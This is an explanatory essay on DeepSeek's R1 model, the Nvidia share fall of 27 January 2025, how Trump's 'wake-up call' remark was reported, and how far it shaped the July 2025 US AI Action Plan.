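# Trump's "wake-up call" remark about DeepSeek and the US AI Action Plan

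## DeepSeek's R1 model and the share-price fall of 27 January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week into his second term as US president, Donald Trump told House Republicans that the release of an AI model by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, should be a "wake-up call" for American industries. He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. The model, R1, had alarmed people because it was free, nearly matched a leading American model on reasoning problems, and appeared to have cost very little to train. Investors sold shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia, which lost more value that day than any US company ever had in a single day. On 23 July, the White House published its national AI policy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".

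### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It began inside High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI in its trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the split from the fund to May 2023. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the US restricted their export. It funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors could not see a business model. In January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees.

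In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, which is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, allowing it to answer questions and write prose or code. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced its own reasoning model, o1, only in September 2024.

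Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek's engineers trained the base version of V3 on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned points for a correct final answer and for setting out its working in the required format. The training software then compared each attempt's score with the average for its group of 16, and adjusted the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The engineers did not show the model how to reason, but its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as it began to check and revise its own steps. This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The engineers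 fixed these problems with several thousand readable worked examples and further rounds of training, which produced R1.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2% for o1, and 97.3% against 96.4% on a broader set of mathematics problems. o1 was ahead on graduate-level science questions, 75.7% to 71.5%, and far ahead on short factual questions, 47.0% to 30.1%. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, since DeepSeek had trouble getting access to that model from mainland China. There was some outside confirmation from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after the site adjusted for writing style. These results did not put China ahead of the US. Patel and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had already shared results for o3, a much stronger successor to o1.

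DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run or modify the model on their own machines. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that an open-weight model's training data and code aren't necessarily public. Taboga also explains that if any company can host a model, the cost of renting chips limits what its maker can charge. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They added that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, which drew none of the same excitement.

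Google's model passed almost unnoticed, which suggests that R1 drew such a strong reaction largely because it was Chinese. Many Americans had assumed that money and export controls secured their country's lead in AI, and R1 seemed to cast doubt on both. Only days before the sell-off, Trump had announced Stargate, a private venture that was to put $500 billion into AI infrastructure. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and some other countries, and Nvidia had responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained on one of these, the H800, which computes as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This hinders training, because a large model trains on thousands of chips at once and they must constantly share results. DeepSeek's engineers overcame much of the problem with software that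 makes the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, so that they spend little time waiting.

The evidence that the controls had failed is weaker than it looked. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before US restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, and Patel and colleagues likewise attribute the size of DeepSeek's chip stock to the lag in the controls. Efficient methods also help whoever has the most hardware. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued on a podcast that there are many ways to turn computing power into better performance, and that American companies had more chips to do it with. Nusca (2025) quoted the podcast in *DeepSeek*, an edition of Fortune's technology newsletter.

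### The training-cost claim

The number that travelled furthest was $5.6 million, which journalists usually rounded up to $6 million. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the calculation is short. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 180,000 hours of work by an H800 chip. The main training run therefore took 2,664,000 chip-hours, a little under two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours on teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 on final tuning, which makes 2,788,000. It then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

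2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 rate is an estimate of what a renter would have paid. The exact rate matters little, because even at double the price the run would have cost only about $11 million.

The calculation's omissions matter a good deal more. DeepSeek's engineers state that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments with designs and data. It therefore leaves out failed experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Patel and colleagues compared the figure to one entry in a product's bill of materials that people had mistaken for the cost of the whole product. V3 also relies on a method for using less memory during a conversation, which DeepSeek had introduced in an earlier model, V2. Patel and colleagues say a team took several months to develop that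 method.

The $5.6 million figure is also for V3, while the model in the news was R1. Few reports distinguished between them. An item in Nusca's newsletter put "under $6 million" at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on developing o1. That compares one training run of a general-purpose model with the development of a reasoning model.

DeepSeek published no cost for R1 itself until 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The supplementary material gives the cost of the additional training as $294,000, again calculated at $2 an hour.

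| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing example data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 additional total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

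Some headlines then announced that R1 had cost $294,000, repeating January's mistake of treating part of the cost as the whole. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly reported that this sum was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The unrounded figures add up to about $5.9 million. That total still excludes the trials DeepSeek first ran with a smaller model on its older A100 chips.

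In January, Patel and colleagues noticed that the R1 paper gave no computing figures, and they inferred that the true number would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek wanted to admit. DeepSeek's September disclosure settles that suspicion if its figures are correct. It states that R1-Zero and R1 together used 512 chips for less than twelve days.

DeepSeek's total spending was much larger. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and a weaker Chinese version, the H20. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at a further $944 million, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware to date. These are outside estimates, and High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading. They are compatible with the $5.6 million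 figure, which covers only the use of 2,048 chips for two months to train one model.

The narrow claim that DeepSeek trained a very good model with strikingly little computing mostly holds. The fair comparison is with other companies' training runs, and Taboga cites estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3 was newer than all three, which explains some of the gap because methods improve quickly. Patel and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters every year. The figure for V3 also comes from DeepSeek itself. Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about it, and Trump wondered in his speech whether it was true.

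The popular account that a small firm built a rival to o1 for $6 million is inaccurate. DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's models, which Patel and colleagues believed were the source of part of its training data. DeepSeek's engineers acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add such text on purpose.

### The sell-off

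On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore, put the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than twice the previous US record of about $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. (Other outlets reported $593 billion or "close to $600 billion".) The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The chip companies Broadcom and Marvell fell 17.4% and 19.1%, and Oracle, one of Stargate's backers, fell 13.8%.

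Nvidia's share price rested on forecasts of how many chips AI companies would buy, and those forecasts assumed that a leading model needed a vast amount of computing. If DeepSeek could train and run one with a fraction of that, the forecasts were too high, and so were the plans for data centres and the power stations to supply them. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that it could mean "less demand for chips". Nvidia's shares also had a lot of room to fall, having risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, according to *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a CNBC report published by NBC DFW.

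The pattern of losses fits this account fairly well. Companies that sold computing equipment fell hardest, and electricity utilities that hoped to supply data centres also fell. The Dow Jones index, which covers a wider range of industries, rose 0.7%, according to Associated Press (2025) closing figures. Meta and Amazon, which are large buyers of Nvidia's chips and might gain from needing fewer, rose slightly. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an exception, since it is also a large buyer but fell 4.2%. Taboga treats all these movements as descriptive only, because companies were reporting earnings over the same days and nobody has isolated DeepSeek's effect.

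Some analysts thought DeepSeek's advance would increase demand for computing power. The investment bank Cantor told its clients that day to buy Nvidia because it expected progress in AI to leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less". Jeremy Kahn made the general argument in Nusca's newsletter, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once technology lets them use it more efficiently. He argued that cost had kept many companies from using AI widely, and that cheap models would make many more uses worthwhile.

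Whether the Jevons argument holds depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If each task needs a tenth of the computing it did, total demand for computing rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. That isn't guaranteed, so anyone who invokes the paradox has to argue for it case by case. Patel and colleagues took a second argument for the same conclusion from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who held that more capable models are worth so much that developers put any savings into training bigger ones. Patel and colleagues thought the Jevons argument "overhyped" but nearer the truth than the panic, and could already see DeepSeek's models affecting the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The optimists were right about the direction of demand. Taboga found that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1's release.

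### The week's delay

The sell-off came oddly late. R1 had been public for a week and the $5.6 million figure for a month. American AI shares had even rallied after R1's release, on Wednesday 22 January, on the news of Stargate.

Specialists responded quickly to R1, according to the timeline in *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, from the newsletter Surface Area. Technology sites covered the release at once, and by that Wednesday people who had tried the model largely agreed that it was as good as DeepSeek claimed. The same day, Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal asked on X whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or the makers of their infrastructure. The New York Times ran a piece on Thursday. Nvidia's shares barely reacted on Thursday or Friday, and users of X did not widely expect a Monday morning crash until Sunday.

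R1 reached a wider audience over those days. DeepSeek had released a free phone app on 10 January, as DW reported, and over the weekend of the 25th it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store. A benchmark table means little to most fund managers, but a Chinese app at the top of the American chart is easy to understand, and anyone could install it and watch R1 work through a problem. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and outside analyses to circulate. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted Bluesky posts about five families of AI models between January 2025 and August 2026, and the launch of R1 produced the highest peak. Stock exchanges close at weekends, so whatever alarm built up on the Saturday and Sunday affected American share prices all at once on Monday morning.

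## What Trump said at Doral and how it was reported

Trump began speaking to House Republicans at 5:33 that afternoon, about an hour and a half after the New York markets closed. They were holding their annual policy retreat at his Doral golf resort near Miami. The official transcript, GovInfo's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), is about 20 pages long. About 280 words of it, on page 16, are about AI.

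### The passage

Trump began by boasting that he had revoked Joe Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations" the previous week, so that AI companies could go back to being the best and not just "the most woken". He then said he had been reading about a company in China with "a faster method of AI and much less expensive method". He said this was good "because you don't have to spend as much money", and that he viewed it "as a positive, as an asset". He expressed some doubt about the story ("if it's fact and if it's true") and said nobody really knew, but he still called it a positive because American companies would do the same and get the same result for less.

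Trump then said, in a widely quoted line, that the release of DeepSeek's AI "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He gave as his reason that "we have the greatest scientists in the world", which he said Chinese leaders had told him. He called it "very unusual" to hear of something like DeepSeek, because Americans always had the ideas and were always first. He then returned to cost, saying DeepSeek could be "very much a positive development" since companies would spend less than "billions and billions" and, he hoped, reach the same solution. He finished by promising to "unleash our tech companies" and "dominate the future like never before", then moved on to the defense bill.

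Trump says "wake-up call" once in the passage and "positive" four times. This is weak evidence that he stressed the welcome more than the warning, since a speaker can put the most weight on something he says only once. But he also welcomed the cheaper method both before and after the warning, and explained at some length why it was good news. The warning's wording ("The release of DeepSeek AI from a Chinese company") sounds like a speechwriter's, while "I've been reading about China" sounds like Trump's own, so he may have read the warning from his prepared text and improvised much of the welcome. The transcript doesn't mark where he left his script, so this is a guess.

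Trump's warning was for industry. He was speaking to lawmakers and asked them for border funding, tax cuts and a defense bill, but he asked them for nothing on AI. The "you" who he said would spend less is a company. His remarks on DeepSeek didn't mention the military, export controls or a race. He also didn't complain about DeepSeek as he did about China elsewhere in the speech, when he accused the country of taking over the Panama Canal and doing most of the damage to North Carolina's furniture business. A listener could still reasonably have heard a contest with China, because "competing to win" implies an opponent and the only rival he named was Chinese.

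Two pages earlier, Trump had promised tariffs on foreign-made computer chips, perhaps as high as 100%, to bring factories back from Taiwan. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) quoted Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, who saw a "clear tension" between the tariffs and Trump's AI ambitions, because a 100% tariff would make data centers much more expensive. The tariffs were the speech's only concrete promise about chips, and they would have raised costs that Trump was glad to see fall.

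### Different versions of the sentence

Reporters published the key sentence in several forms, with minor differences. C-SPAN's transcription, which Townhall reproduced, has the same words as the official one. In the first Reuters report from Miami, Bose and Mason wrote "DeepSeek, AI from a Chinese company," where the commas make "AI from a Chinese company" a description of DeepSeek. The Hill used the same commas in its news story but left them out of its list of takeaways, *Trump addresses House Republicans at Florida retreat*.

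In the AFP version, published in Cebu Daily News' *China's DeepSeek AI a 'wake-up call' for US*, Trump's sentence begins "Hopefully, the release of DeepSeek AI", so he is hoping for a wake-up call. The official transcript puts "hopefully" at the end of the previous sentence, where he is hoping that companies will get the same result for less. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) and NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies* (2025) printed the word in both places. The official placement is more likely to be right, because C-SPAN also began the sentence at "The release" and Trump said "hopefully" again a few lines later about reaching the same solution.

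Other outlets omitted some of Trump's words. NTD split the sentence in two and stopped at "competing", as did Silicon UK's *Trump Says DeepSeek Is AI 'Wake-Up Call'*. Leaving out "to win" makes the warning milder. International Business Times' *Trump Says DeepSeek AI Should Be 'Wake Up Call'* has "DeepSeek from an AI company", which omits "Chinese" and with it most of the reason for alarm.

Three accounts of the remark added a race that Trump had not mentioned, and these additions matter more than the omissions. Fortune reported his call to compete and added that it came "amid a global AI race". On 30 January the law firm Mintz, in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025), quoted him up to "competing to win" and then added "to the AI race against China" in its own words. Turkel, in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, a report for the Hudson Institute,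 wrote that Trump had stressed the need to stay "laser-focused" on winning the AI race. The inference was easy to make that week, but anyone who read the remark in these versions would take it as a statement about rivalry between two countries.

### The headlines

Most news stories reported both Trump's warning and his favorable remarks. Their headlines usually had room for only one, and editors mostly chose the warning, including for the Reuters story in The Star (2025) and The Daily Wire's *'Should Be a Wake-Up Call'*, which printed the favorable remarks in full further down. The ten headlines below show this pattern, though they aren't a systematic sample of the coverage.

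| Outlet | Whom the headline warned | Favorable half in the headline? |
|---|---|---|
| The Hill | "US tech giants" | No |
| NTD | "US Tech Companies" | No |
| The Daily Wire | US tech companies | No |
| International Business Times | "US Tech Industry" | No, but in a subheading |
| The Star | "US industry" | No |
| Cebu Daily News | "US" | No |
| DW | Nobody in particular | No, but in a subheading |
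| Silicon UK | Nobody in particular | No |
| Fortune | "U.S. tech" | Yes |
| Axios | No warning | Yes |

Half of these outlets took "our industries" to mean technology companies, and The Hill narrowed it further to tech giants. That is a fair reading, since the passage is about firms that spend billions on AI, although "industries" could cover other businesses too. The Daily Wire added that Trump wanted the companies to compete harder against China.

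Fortune included both the warning and the welcome in its headline, but went a little too far when it wrote that Trump "welcomes China's AI gains". He had welcomed a cheaper method that American companies could copy. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) is the only headline of the ten without the warning. Axios arguably had the better story, since it was surprising to hear a president call DeepSeek's development good news on the day it caused Nvidia's record loss in market value.

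### What Trump and his press secretary said next

Reporters asked Trump about DeepSeek again that night on his flight back to Washington. The American Presidency Project's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2025) has the transcript. Discussing the fall in share prices, he said DeepSeek's technology "could be good" because cheaper AI would benefit the US too. When a reporter asked whether the US might lose its AI supremacy, he replied that other people would announce something better as soon as the following week. Asked whether he was concerned about Chinese dominance, he said, "No, we're going to dominate. We'll dominate everything."

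Trump doesn't use the phrase "wake-up call" in that transcript, which the archive could not check against audio. Yet on 28 January his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that he had called DeepSeek a wake-up call while on the plane. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt* (2025), she blamed the Biden administration, saying it had "sat on their hands" while China developed its AI, and presented Trump's orders as a way of "restoring American AI dominance". She also said that the National Security Council was looking into the security implications, but she left out Trump's view that cheaper AI was a good thing. Within a day, the White House had reduced his remark to a warning, as headline writers also did.

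Trump himself did not change his mind. On 7 February, a reporter in the Oval Office asked him whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan* (2025) records his answer as "No, I think it's happening." He added that if the reports were correct, AI would cost much less than people had thought, which was "a very good development, not a bad development". The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, called the answer "forthright" and "pragmatic" and listed it with the repeal of Biden's AI order as a sign of where policy was going.

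Eleven days after Doral, speaking without a script and given the chance to call DeepSeek a threat, Trump repeated the same opinion with the same condition. This is the best evidence that the favorable half of the Doral passage was not a slip.

### Sputnik and the rival remedies

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump ally, raised the alarm before Trump did, posting on X on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner's *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (2025) reported the post at 9 a.m. on the 27th, eight and a half hours before Trump spoke. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, used the comparison to argue that Congress should invest in AI, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI Arms Race With China* (2025).

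"Wake-up call" is too common an expression to trace to one person, and it goes naturally with Sputnik. Rampell (2025), an investor at Andreessen's firm, used the two together on 31 January in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. Rampell recalled that the Soviet satellite of October 1957 frightened the US government into an expensive crash program that put men on the moon by 1969. That history supports Schumer's case for public money better than it supports Trump's position, since Trump had told industry to do the work.

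The Sputnik comparison is also rather flattering to DeepSeek, because the Soviet Union had launched the world's first satellite, whereas DeepSeek had roughly matched o1, a model OpenAI had announced four months earlier. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejected the comparison on the different ground that R1 was one of several releases. Three other Chinese labs had announced models around the same time that they claimed could match o1.

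People who agreed that the US had to respond disagreed about how. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wanted less regulation. Meyer quoted his post that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive", so the White House did use the word "race" that week, though Trump did not use it in his speech. Sacks argued that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI safety rules because they held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. If so, DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that regulation was holding American companies back.

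At a briefing during the same retreat, House Speaker Mike Johnson called China "a terrible trading partner" that steals intellectual property, and said it was now "trying to get a leg up on us on AI". NTD also quoted him calling this "a serious threat" to the economy and security. Johnson added that the president took it seriously and would deal with it appropriately. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told reporters that the US could not let the party's models put national security at risk or exploit American technology.

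Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, wanted faster innovation at home and tighter controls on chips. CSIS took R1 as a sign that Chinese developers could quickly innovate around the controls. Supporters of the controls could reasonably point to DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, whom the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* quoted as saying that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang would naturally like the bans lifted, but his complaint is consistent with DeepSeek's training V3 on Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes that choice to the smaller supply, lower quality and weaker software of Chinese chips. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls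 had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

Others concluded that the US needed more open models. Itamar Friedman, who runs the Israeli coding company Qodo and used to work at Alibaba, told Meyer that open-source models could be as impressive as closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the administration should invest in smaller companies and universities, now that leading research seemed to need fewer chips. This remedy is the closest to what Trump said he liked about DeepSeek. Trump expected American companies to adopt the cheaper method and save money, which they could do quickly only because DeepSeek had published its model and explained how it worked.

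## How far the remark shaped the AI Action Plan of July 2025

DeepSeek itself probably influenced the AI Action Plan more than Trump's remark did. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan, spoke publicly about R1 in the week of the sell-off, and some of the plan's recommendations address worries that R1 had raised. Trump's remark in January told American industries to focus on competing to win, and the plan the White House published in July has the same emphasis on winning. But Trump had ordered the plan four days before he spoke at Doral, and the finished document contains neither "DeepSeek" nor "wake-up call".

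### The order of events

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January | Biden signs an order on building AI infrastructure |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI safety; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate |
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which commissions the plan |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%; Trump speaks at Doral |
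| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance speaks at a summit in Paris |
| February and March | The White House consults the public on the plan |
| 26 March | Trump writes to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the plan; Trump speaks at its launch |

In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The 180 days ran out on 22 July and the White House published the plan a day later, so the Doral remark doesn't seem to have changed the timetable either.

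These dates rule out the Doral remark as the reason for having a plan. They don't quite rule out DeepSeek, because R1 had been public for three days when Trump signed the order. But the order doesn't mention China or any foreign model. It targets AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and Biden's AI policies, which Trump had started to undo within hours of his inauguration, as the law journal Just Security noted.

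Both administrations were also talking about competition before DeepSeek frightened investors. Biden's order of 14 January was about the infrastructure the US needed for "economic competitiveness" in AI, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* (U.S. Code). Trump left that order in force until the day he launched his own plan. At the Stargate announcement, he said that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). He added that the money for the project would normally have gone abroad, particularly to China, and promised emergency declarations so that companies could generate electricity at their own data centers.

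Trump had not yet called AI a race. Executive Order 14179 mentions dominance but doesn't contain the word "race". The plan's introduction later described the order as "calling for America to retain dominance in this global race".

### Where the race came from

Sacks is the most likely person to have added the description of AI as a race. He was calling it a race on the day of the Doral speech, when Trump was not. The next day, he estimated in an interview that the American lead was three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

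That week Sacks also said that Americans should not accept a world in which China could outcompete them in AI and "reap the economic and military benefits". MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site, published the quotation on 30 January. The plan's second sentence states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". The phrase is fairly ordinary and the two uses are six months apart, so the similarity doesn't prove a connection. But Sacks signed the plan, and the similarity suggests that he already had its opening argument in mind when he discussed China's progress. He said Trump had "started this in his first week in office" by rescinding Biden's order, and did not trace the argument to Doral.

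The plan has a much clearer debt to Vance, who spoke at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris, on 11 February. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities:

- making American AI the "gold standard" globally
- avoiding excessive regulation
- removing ideological bias from AI
- keeping AI's growth favorable to workers

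All four are in the plan's introduction, which repeats word for word the phrase "gold standard" and a sentence from the speech about regulation "paralyzing" a promising technology. Vance also spoke of AI as something to win, saying that its future "will be won by building" (The Washington Times, 2025).

DeepSeek could have influenced the plan through Vance. He accused foreign adversaries of using AI software to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. That would fit a Chinese chatbot, and Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) mentioned efforts in Congress to limit a Chinese AI product's use on security grounds. But Vance added that this was "hardly new", which suggests he was not thinking only of a model released three weeks earlier. He also said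 that the US led in AI and would continue to do so, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

DeepSeek could also have influenced the plan more broadly through the public consultation, to which more than 10,000 people and organizations responded in the two months after the sell-off. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, found many of their ideas in the plan, including support for open models, faster building permits, limits on state AI laws and better security for AI laboratories. DeepSeek was still recent news, and American AI companies could cite a strong Chinese rival to support almost anything they already wanted from the government. The drafters could have accepted such arguments without naming DeepSeek.

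The plan left out some of what respondents proposed. CSET notes that many of them, including Google, stressed immigration as a way to keep America's advantage in AI talent, but the plan does not address it. Any influence DeepSeek had through the consultation did not depend on the president's choice of words at Doral.

The plan's first page quotes Trump, but not the Doral remark. The quotation begins with "a new frontier of scientific discovery" and warns that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies". It probably comes from his letter of 26 March to Kratsios, whom the Senate had confirmed the day before. In *Letter to Michael Kratsios*, Trump (2025) recalled that "the Apollo Program won us the space race". The drafters could have used the Doral remark as the president's line about competition, but they chose a different one. They may have preferred a grander sentence, or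 one that didn't come with praise for a Chinese company's methods.

The plan also opens with a comparison to the space race: "Just like we won the space race," the US and its allies must win this one. Marc Andreessen and Chuck Schumer had compared R1 to Sputnik in January, so DeepSeek may have helped popularize the comparison. The plan's version has a different lesson, though, because it refers to the eventual US victory rather than the early Soviet lead.

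Kratsios also looked further back in an April speech in Texas, where he blamed China's rise as a technological rival on "decades of feckless American leaders" and said the US had subsidized Chinese growth for 30 years (The Washington Times, 2025).

### What the plan contains

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) runs to 23 pages and has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It presents AI as a race but contains surprisingly little about China. The introduction mentions competitors without naming China, which appears only later, in passages on its AI models, its power grid and its influence in international bodies. The plan names no Chinese AI company and does not mention the panic that a Chinese model caused in January 2025. Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser, state that America currently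 leads in models, computing hardware and data-center construction.

Four of the recommendations nevertheless match concerns that DeepSeek raised.

The AI Action Plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values". It describes open-weight models as having "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world could adopt them as standards. The proposed measures are modest. The government would help startups and academics get computing power and encourage small businesses to use open models, but developers could still keep their models closed.

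DeepSeek's success makes this recommendation easier to understand, since R1 had shown how quickly a free Chinese model could win users abroad. The recommendation also resembles Itamar Friedman's proposal in January to support smaller companies and universities. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. But the plan's stated reasons concern flexibility, sensitive data, research and global standards, and DeepSeek was not the only Chinese developer of open models. The newsletter Interconnects, commenting on this part of the plan, pointed to startups' use of Alibaba's Qwen models.

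The plan recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. A separate recommendation asks CAISI to look for backdoors and other security weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, and to measure how capable and widely used those systems are. CSET describes the censorship tests as "clearly focused on increasingly popular models from Chinese developers". That is surely right, and DeepSeek's models were an obvious example in July 2025. The recommendation for censorship tests is also the one closest to the security review of DeepSeek that Karoline Leavitt had mentioned on 28 January. Vance's complaint about censorship explains it equally well, and the two may well have reinforced each other.

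**Intelligence on foreign AI projects.** The AI Action Plan recommends that intelligence agencies, CAISI and other bodies collect and share information on foreign frontier projects that might affect national security. The link to R1 seems weak, although this seems a natural response to such a surprise. The item is in a section on AI adoption, directly after one that compares how quickly American and foreign militaries are adopting AI tools. DeepSeek had also published its models and V3's training cost before the sell-off, so spies were not needed to uncover them.

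To tighten export controls on chips, the plan recommends using location checks to make sure advanced chips aren't in "countries of concern", working more closely with intelligence agencies to find diverted chips, and adding controls on components of chip-making machines. DeepSeek had prompted argument over export controls, and people on both sides cited it. But it is a weak case for better enforcement, because a location check can catch a smuggled chip but not one that a company bought legally before the rules changed, as DeepSeek apparently did with its H800s.

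The CAISI tests are therefore the recommendation most plausibly connected with DeepSeek, followed by the support for open models. The recommendations on intelligence and chips would make sense even if R1 had never existed. In all four cases, the evidence for a link is subject matter and timing. CSET and Interconnects explain what the recommendations could achieve against Chinese models in general, but they give no evidence of why the recommendations were written.

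Much of the rest of the plan continues what Trump was doing before Doral. He had attacked Biden's rules and "ideological bias" in his first week, and had promised faster power generation when he announced Stargate. On the day the plan was released, he signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it, covering permits for data centers, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in government. None was mainly about open models, tests of Chinese systems, intelligence or chip enforcement.

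Trump's welcome for cheaper AI left even less trace in the plan than his warning did. The nearest equivalent is the help for startups and academics who can't afford computing power. Otherwise, the AI Action Plan calls for "vast AI infrastructure and the energy to power it". Fox News reported that Sacks told journalists at a briefing on the plan that the country had to lead in data centers and in the energy to run them.

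### Trump's speech of 23 July

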